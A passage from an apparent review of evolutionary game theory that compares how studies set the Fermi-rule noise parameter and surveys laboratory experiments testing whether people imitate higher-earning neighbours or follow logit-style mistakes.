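Recent papers use very different values. *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* (2026) sets K to 0.01 on a square lattice of 10,000 players. *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* (2025) uses β = 10 in its lattice simulations and calls this strong selection, although some of its analytical results assume weak selection. *Reputation-driven Cooperation in Lattice-based Decentralized Federated Learning through Evolutionary Game Theory* (Huynh, Vinh and colleagues, 2026) uses β = 0.3 for devices that train a machine-learning model together without a central server. Pereda and Muller use K = 0.1 for their prisoner's dilemma with watchful cooperators.

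| Study | Reported value | Payoffs compared | Equivalent β on average payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* | K = 0.01 | From four neighbours | At least 100 |
| Pereda and Muller | K = 0.1 | Totals, with 4 or 16 neighbours on average | About 40 or 160 |
| *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* | β = 10 | Totals from four neighbours | 40 |
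| Huynh and colleagues | β = 0.3 | Totals from four neighbours, averaged over rounds | 1.2 |

The last column leaves out the size of the payoffs, which can matter as much as β. In the simulations by Huynh and colleagues, training the model costs 3. A payoff lead of 3 per game gives a copying probability of 0.97, so selection there is strong. Pereda and Muller compare sparse and dense networks at K = 0.1, but the two values listed for them show that this changes the strength of selection as well as the number of neighbours. K = 0.4 on the dense networks would roughly match the selection strength of K = 0.1 on the sparse ones.

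Some papers also describe the parameter incorrectly. Huynh and colleagues call K the "selection intensity", although they correctly add that a very large K brings the probability of copying close to one half. A reader who mistook K = 0.1 for a selection strength of 0.1 would calculate a probability of 0.525, instead of 0.99995, that a player copies someone who earned 1 more.

The Fermi rule matches the replicator equation only when β times the payoff difference is small, so no particular value of β can guarantee the match, although LaCroix and Mohseni write that a selection intensity of 1 gives the replicator equation. At β = 1, the approximation is fairly good for a payoff difference of 1, where it gives 0.5 and the exact value, tanh(1/2), is 0.46. It is useless for a difference of 10, where it gives 5 and the exact value is about 1.

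The same K gives different selection strengths for total and average payoffs, and results on lattices can depend heavily on K. The phrase "without losing generality" therefore needs care when it describes a choice of K. *Optimal distribution of incentives for public cooperation in heterogeneous interaction environments* (2014) uses it when setting K to 0.1 on scale-free networks for both kinds of payoff.

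### What a robustness check should vary

A useful check varies K widely enough to change how players behave. *Deterministic Frequency--Domain Inference of Network Topology and Hidden Components via Structure--Behavior Scaling* (2025), which infers who is connected to whom from players' payoffs, tests its method under both nearly random and nearly deterministic copying. Pereda and Muller repeated eight of their cases at K = 0.05 and K = 0.2. In all eight, cooperation increased when players were influenced by watchful people beyond their immediate neighbours, and the increase changed by only 0.02 to 0.03 on average. But even at K = 0.2, a player has a 0.993 probability of copying someone who earned 1 more, so the check provides little evidence about populations that copy less reliably.

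Other choices can matter more than K. In the same eight cases, reducing the population from 1,000 to 250 changed the increase by 0.16 on average. On networks with hubs, a check should also include comparing total with average payoffs and shifting the zero point of the payoffs. It should include another update rule, because Roca and colleagues conclude from their review that such details can change results qualitatively.

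Repeating a full study at other noise levels takes a lot of computation. Pereda and Muller's main study covers 3,872 combinations of settings with 100 runs each, so testing all of them at two more noise levels would add about 774,000 runs.

Small values of K also require much longer runs. On the square lattice at b = 1.05, a defector whose payoff is 0.1 higher than a cooperating neighbour's copies that neighbour about once in four comparisons at K = 0.1, once in 22,000 at K = 0.01 and once in 485 million at K = 0.005. If a simulation is too short for such copying to happen, its results describe K = 0 instead of a small positive K. Pereda and Muller stop a run once the average share of cooperators changes by less than one percentage point between successive blocks of 100 generations, so a run can stop while the population is still changing slowly.

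Calculation can sometimes replace some of these runs. Takiguchi and Nemoto solved their public goods game at K = 0 and at very large K, so only the values in between needed simulation. Locating a threshold precisely by simulation takes far more work. Villegas and Meloni needed about 460 million runs to study how cooperation spreads at the threshold of their two-player game.

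## Do people revise their strategies as these rules say?

Laboratory experiments partly support each rule. They address whether people copy neighbours who earn more, whether their chance of switching follows an S-shaped curve, and whether one β fits different people and games. A good fit to the curve does not necessarily show that people copy neighbours who earn more.

### A Fermi curve fitted to students

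In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010), Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues designed an experiment to resemble the simulations. They had 400 first-semester biology students play a prisoner's dilemma for 25 rounds in groups of 16. Each group sat on a virtual 4 × 4 lattice whose edges wrapped around, so everyone had four neighbours. In 15 groups the neighbours stayed the same, and in the other ten the computer reshuffled them every round. Each round, players made one choice that applied to their games with all four neighbours. The payoffs were R = €0.30, S = 0, T = €0.40 and P = €0.10. Players then saw what each neighbour had chosen and earned.

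Fixed neighbours did not increase cooperation. It started at about 70% in both treatments and declined in both, with no significant difference between them. No stable clusters of cooperators formed.

At the start, 62% of decisions matched unconditional imitation, only modestly above the 50% expected from random choice between two options. The unexplained share fell by about 4% of its value per round, from 38% to about 15% by the end. In simulations that fit the cooperation levels, players choose at random 76% of the time at first and 30% of the time in the last round, and otherwise copy the best earner. Helbing and Yu (2010), in *The Future of Social Experimenting*, also argue that exploration kept neighbours from building up cooperation in the time an experiment allows.

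Some of this exploration can be seen directly, when players switched to a strategy that none of their neighbours was using. Defectors whose four neighbours all defected switched to cooperation in 25% of 1,400 cases. Cooperators surrounded by cooperators switched to defection 28% of the time, though there were only 45 cases. No imitation rule allows either switch at any noise level, and models that add mutation usually assume much lower rates.

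Traulsen and colleagues fitted the Fermi function to the 4,315 decisions in which a player had at least one neighbour using the other strategy. They used the payoff gap to the best earner among those neighbours, whereas the Fermi rule uses a random neighbour. They estimated β = 1.20 ± 0.25 per euro, which means a player 40 cents behind switches with probability 0.62 and a player 40 cents ahead with probability 0.38. Multiplying β by R − P and by the four games, as in the conversion above, gives 0.96. In simulations of the weak prisoner's dilemma on a square lattice, cooperation does best when this product is about 12.5. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that people follow payoffs far less closely than the simulated players who sustain cooperation.

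The fit has a weakness caused by the game's payoffs. A cooperator can earn at most 20 cents more than their best-paid defecting neighbour, and a defector can earn at most 20 cents less than a cooperating one. The right half of the curve therefore comes almost entirely from cooperators and the left half almost entirely from defectors. If cooperators switched strategies more often than defectors regardless of payoffs, a single curve fitted to both groups would still slope upwards.

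Traulsen and colleagues also fitted cooperators and defectors separately, and both slopes were lower, at 0.67 ± 0.28 for cooperators and 0.99 ± 0.23 for defectors. At equal payoffs, the separate curves give a cooperator a 0.53 chance of switching and a defector a 0.31 chance, whereas the Fermi rule gives both 0.5. The noise therefore depends on a player's current strategy as well as on payoffs, so it is not symmetric in Blume's sense.

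### Moody conditional cooperation

Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010) used a larger lattice in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, in case clusters need more room. They placed 169 student volunteers from an engineering campus near Madrid on a 13 × 13 lattice with eight neighbours each, as in Nowak and May's simulations. Two cooperators earned 7 cents each, a defector earned 10 cents from a cooperator, and anyone facing a defector earned nothing. The same people played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, 60 with neighbours reshuffled every round, and 58 with new fixed neighbours.

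Cooperation began above 50% and took about 25 rounds to settle at a low level. In the last part, it began at 32% and settled sooner. With reshuffled neighbours, it stayed near 20% throughout, roughly the level the fixed lattices reached.

More than 70% of choices matched unconditional imitation, but this is not strong evidence that players imitated their neighbours. Grujić and colleagues shuffled the players' positions a thousand times on a computer, keeping each person's sequence of choices, and the match was about as good. In the questionnaire afterwards, no player reported copying the best earner, although they had seen their neighbours' payoffs. Simulated imitators on the same lattice ended with almost full cooperation or none, never near the level observed in the experiment.

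A player's own choice in the previous round and the number of neighbours who had cooperated did predict what the player did next. After cooperating, people were more likely to cooperate again the more cooperators they had seen. In the last part of the experiment, they were more likely than not to do so if at least three of their eight neighbours had cooperated. After defecting, people seldom cooperated, and did so slightly less often when more neighbours had cooperated. Grujić and colleagues call this pattern moody conditional cooperation. In the last part, it described 91 of the players, while 69 always or mostly defected and nine always or mostly cooperated.

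When neighbours were reshuffled, the first of these responses disappeared and even reversed. This suggests that players had been reciprocating when their neighbours stayed the same, since it makes little sense to reciprocate towards people they will probably not meet in the next round.

Carlos Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues ran a much larger experiment in 2012. *Gender Differences in Cooperation* reports 1,229 volunteers, all final-year pupils from 42 high schools in Aragón, Spain. According to *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016), 625 played on a 25 × 25 lattice with four neighbours each, and the rest played on a network where the number of neighbours varied. Cooperation fell from about 60% to about 35% on both networks. The hubs that help cooperators in many simulations made no visible difference.

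In 2014 Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro, Traulsen and others compared data from three lattice experiments. They found moody conditional cooperation in all three and no detectable influence of neighbours' payoffs.

If that is right, the problem extends beyond the Fermi rule to the replicator rule, unconditional imitation and death–birth updating, which all depend on neighbours' earnings. Adjusting K cannot fix a rule that uses the wrong information. If nobody responds to earnings, that would also explain why the networks had no effect, because higher earnings could not help clusters of cooperators spread. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) gave simulated players the behaviour seen in Grujić's experiment and found that networks neither raised nor lowered cooperation compared with a well-mixed population.

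A public goods experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) had groups of 24 people play online on five networks, ranging from separate cliques to a random network. The type of network had no significant effect on average contributions.

### Hiding the payoffs

Imitation can also produce moody conditional cooperation, so the pattern alone does not rule it out. With the payoffs in Grujić's experiment, a defector earns 20 cents beside two cooperators and 60 beside six, so it has less reason to copy anyone when more neighbours cooperate. A cooperator earns 14 cents beside two cooperators and 42 beside six, and in the second case it also has fewer defectors to copy. If players imitate, then, both cooperators and defectors should be more likely to repeat their last move when more neighbours cooperate.

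These findings also follow if people attend only to their own payoffs. *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin* (2016) proposes that players compare their payoff with an aspiration level. If people repeat a choice that earned at least 25 cents and tend to drop one that earned less, cooperators keep cooperating when at least four neighbours cooperate, and defectors keep defecting when at least three neighbours cooperate. The network hardly mattered in the paper's simulations, as in the experiments. *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) also favours learning over imitation.

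Hiding neighbours' payoffs should distinguish imitators, who need to see what others earn, from aspiration learners, who don't. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, tested this with 144 participants, mostly students in Brussels, who played 50 rounds on 4 × 4 lattices. The payoffs were R = 5, S = 0, T = 6 and P = 1, with each point worth two cents. Eighty participants saw their neighbours' choices and payoffs, and 64 saw only the choices.

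Cooperation fell from about 50% to about 30% whether or not players saw the payoffs. The overall distributions of cooperation and earnings did not differ significantly between the two treatments, but individual decisions did. Grujić and Lenaerts fitted a logistic curve to the probability of switching, and its slope was 0.064 per point of payoff gap when players saw the payoffs and 0.026 when they did not.

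| Payoff gap to neighbours | Chance of switching, payoffs shown | Chance of switching, payoffs hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points behind | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Equal | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 10 points ahead | 0.18 | 0.24 |

This is the best evidence that people use their neighbours' payoffs, because the two treatments differed only in what the screen displayed. Grujić and Lenaerts caution that seeing others do better might provoke an emotional reaction instead of a decision to copy them, and with only two options the result looks the same.

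The players in the last column could not see the payoffs, but their switching still followed the payoff gaps, with a slope about 40% as steep as in the other treatment. They could see who cooperated, and payoff gaps depend on that, so a response to choices shows up as a response to payoffs. The same must be possible in the data behind Traulsen's estimate, so an upward-sloping Fermi curve is weak evidence of imitation unless the experiment includes a comparison group that cannot see the payoffs.

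Earlier results were mixed. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues re-analysed the decisions of Traulsen's 400 students in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (2012), and Grujić and Lenaerts describe its evidence for imitation as borderline. Oliver Kirchkamp and Rosemarie Nagel found in 2007 that it made no difference whether players saw each neighbour's payoff or only the average payoff of each strategy, but both groups saw enough to imitate. In a market experiment the same year, Jose Apesteguia and colleagues found that people imitated when they saw the profits of their own competitors rather than those of people in other markets. The effect grew with the difference in profit, as it did in Brussels.

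### When networks have helped

One reply to the negative results is that the experiments used unfavourable payoffs. David Rand and colleagues reported in 2014 that a fixed network can stabilise cooperation if the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeds the number of neighbours, which is also the weak-selection condition under death–birth updating. For a general prisoner's dilemma they calculate the ratio as

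(R + T − S − P)/(T + P − R − S).

This gives 3 for Traulsen's experiment, where players had four neighbours, and 5.7 for the Madrid experiment, where they had eight. Neither met the condition. A 2018 experiment by Li and colleagues supported it.

The Brussels experiment tested the condition directly, with a ratio of 5 and four neighbours. Grujić and Lenaerts expected 45% to 60% cooperation but observed 30% to 40%, and defectors earned significantly more than cooperators. They say Gracia-Lázaro's experiment also met the condition. Perhaps the ratio has to exceed the number of neighbours by a wider margin, but nobody has established how wide.

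Another reply is that in most of these experiments, one decision applied to all neighbours, so a player could not punish a defector without also hurting the cooperators. *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (2018) notes that letting people decide separately for each neighbour has raised cooperation on fixed networks. The network does have an effect here, but it works through reciprocity between pairs, so it does not support models in which cooperation spreads because people copy high earners.

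Who occupies which position in the network may also matter. The 2025 paper *Coordination of network heterogeneity and individual preferences promotes collective fairness* used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer. The experimenters identified responders with a strong preference for fairness. When these people were placed at the hubs, offers in the network became fairer. An experiment that fills the hubs at random could miss this effect.

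### Are costly mistakes rarer?

Tests of the logit rule have mostly used coordination games. Researchers have examined whether people make mistakes more often when the loss in payoff is small, as the logit rule predicts, or equally often whatever the loss, as under a fixed error rate.

Mäs and Helbing (2020), in *Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions*, describe experiments in which 260 participants, in groups of 20 arranged around a circle, chose between red and blue for 150 rounds. Half of each group was assigned red and half blue. Players earned one point for each of four neighbours who chose the same colour as they did, plus a bonus of one or three points for choosing their assigned colour. Before each round, they saw only their neighbours' previous choices.

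About 96% of choices were best responses to those colours. Mäs and Helbing withheld the neighbours' payoffs to make imitating successful players impossible, so this result does not show that people prefer best response to imitation.

The other 4% are more informative about the logit rule. The fitted β was 1.5 per point, with a standard error of 0.02. At that value, the probability of a mistake is 0.18 if it loses the player one point, 0.011 if it loses three, and 0.0006 if it loses five. Mäs and Nax (2016), in *A behavioral study of "noise" in coordination games*, confirmed that deviations were less frequent when they lost the player more, which would not happen with a fixed error rate. They also found that deviations depended on past payoffs in ways that suggest trial and error, and that some people deviated more than others.

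These rare mistakes changed what whole groups did. In the first network, each player had two neighbours who shared their own colour and two who did not. If everyone starts with their own colour and the bonus is one point, noiseless best response keeps them there forever. Simulated logit players with β = 1.5 typically all end up using one colour, because two well-placed mistakes can set off a chain of best responses around the circle. Each of the three groups of people also ended up using one colour. With a bonus of three points, both the simulated players and the people kept to their own colours.

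The second network linked each player only to people whose own colour was different. With a bonus of one point, simulated best responders all switch colour every round, because each expects the others to keep theirs. Simulated logit players do much the same for all 150 rounds. In all three groups, real players stopped switching and quickly agreed on a colour. The logit rule with the same β failed to predict this because people can notice a pattern and think a step ahead.

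Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, reached a different conclusion about mistakes. They ran 12 sessions at a university in Hong Kong, each with 20 people and 200 rounds. Everyone played everyone else, and each session had two groups that wanted to coordinate on different actions. Players knew both groups' payoffs and learned after each round how many people had chosen each action. More than 92% of choices were best responses.

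Lim and Neary found that deviations from the best response became less likely as its payoff rose, but the payoff of the deviation made no consistent difference. The logit rule requires both payoffs to matter, and they did not find both effects together in any of the 12 sessions. Deviations also came in runs. People who had just deviated did so again about half the time, while those who had just chosen a best response deviated 3% to 4% of the time. In exit surveys, some said they had deviated to signal their unhappiness with the current outcome.

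Part of this result is compatible with players making mistakes at a rate that depends on how many points they would lose. In this game, each extra player who chooses an action raises that action's payoff and lowers the other's by fixed amounts, which are 3.0 and 2.3 points for members of the larger group in the first version of the game. Within a group, the loss from deviating can therefore be inferred from the payoff of the best response, and a regression will struggle to separate the effects of the two actions' payoffs.

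The same overlap affects Lim and Neary's evidence that deviations are directed, meaning that people deviate towards the action their group prefers. In the first version, when one action was the best response, the group that liked it deviated from it 2% of the time and the other group 21% of the time. But once everyone had settled on that action, a player who deviated lost 57 points in the first group and only 33 in the second, so the logit rule also predicts a difference in this direction. The runs of deviations are stronger evidence against the logit rule, because under that rule a mistake in one round does not make a mistake in the next more likely when the payoffs stay the same.

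Lim and Neary later co-wrote *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* (Hwang, Lim, Neary and Newton, 2018), whose experiments suggest that deviations depend on payoffs after all and are also intentional. These distinctions affect which division of gains becomes the norm in the long run. If logit players deviate intentionally, meaning only towards outcomes they would prefer, the model leads to the Egalitarian solution, which gives both sides equal gains. Without that restriction it leads to a different division, and error rates that ignore payoffs lead to still other divisions.

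If players make some deviations to send a message, other players may interpret them that way. Frey, Corten and Buskens found in *Equilibrium Selection in Network Coordination Games* that experienced players coordinated on the higher-payoff equilibrium even though the other one was risk-dominant. Players' reactions to deviations also cast doubt on the idea that noise favours the risk-dominant equilibrium.

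### How firm is the S-shape?

The colour experiments give the clearest support for the logistic curve. Mäs and Helbing plot how often people chose blue against how many more or fewer points it would earn them, from seven fewer to seven more, and the shares lie close to the logistic function. Only odd differences could occur, so the data cover only four sizes of mistake: one, three, five and seven points. That is enough to reject a constant error rate, but a curve based on normally distributed errors would probably fit about as well. Lim and Neary got qualitatively the same results from regressions with either curve.

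The evidence on imitation covers too little of the Fermi rule's S-shaped curve to confirm its shape, because the data don't reach the flat ends. In Traulsen's experiment, cooperators could face payoff gaps from 20 cents ahead to €1.60 behind. Over that range, their fitted chance of switching rises from 0.49 to 0.77 in nearly a straight line, so a linear rule would describe their behavior almost equally well.

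### Does one β fit everyone?

The slopes from the two lattice experiments can be put on the same scales, although they measure the payoff gap somewhat differently.

| Experiment | β as fitted | β per euro | β × (R − P) over four games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 1.20 per euro | 1.2 | 0.96 |
| Grujić and Lenaerts, payoffs shown | 0.064 per point | 3.2 | 1.03 |
| Grujić and Lenaerts, payoffs hidden | 0.026 per point | 1.3 | 0.42 |

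In the two experiments where players saw their neighbours' payoffs, sensitivity per euro differs by a factor of almost three, but sensitivity relative to the game's payoffs is nearly the same. With only two experiments, this could be a coincidence. The colour experiments also suggest that money is the wrong scale for measuring sensitivity. Mäs and Helbing paid two Swiss francs per point but for only three of the 150 rounds, so a point was worth 0.04 francs on average, and β was about 38 per franc. Their players compared their own options, which is a different and perhaps easier task than learning from neighbours.

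Frydman and Nunnari (2025), in *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, tested whether noise adapts to the range of payoffs. They propose that people use limited mental resources to tell apart the payoffs they expect to encounter. Subjects coordinated more often when the payoffs in their games came from a narrower range, and Frydman and Nunnari attribute nearly half of the variability in behaviour to this kind of noise. A β estimated from one set of games may therefore fail in another, even if the two sets share some games. It does not always fail, since economists have used an error parameter estimated from two-person coordination games to predict play among three people.

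Sensitivity also changes with experience. Unexplained choices became rarer over 25 rounds in Traulsen's experiment, and deviations became rarer over 200 rounds in Lim and Neary's. A single β for a whole session averages players' early exploration with their later, more settled play.

Giving every simulated player the same average rule can hide differences that affect their earnings. Grujić and colleagues simulated their Madrid experiment with everyone following the same average version of moody conditional cooperation. Cooperation was 28% in the first part and 22% in the last, close to what they had observed, but the players' earnings were far too similar and too few players nearly always cooperated or nearly always defected. When they gave the simulated population the observed mixture of types, the spread of earnings matched the experiment and the level of cooperation hardly changed.
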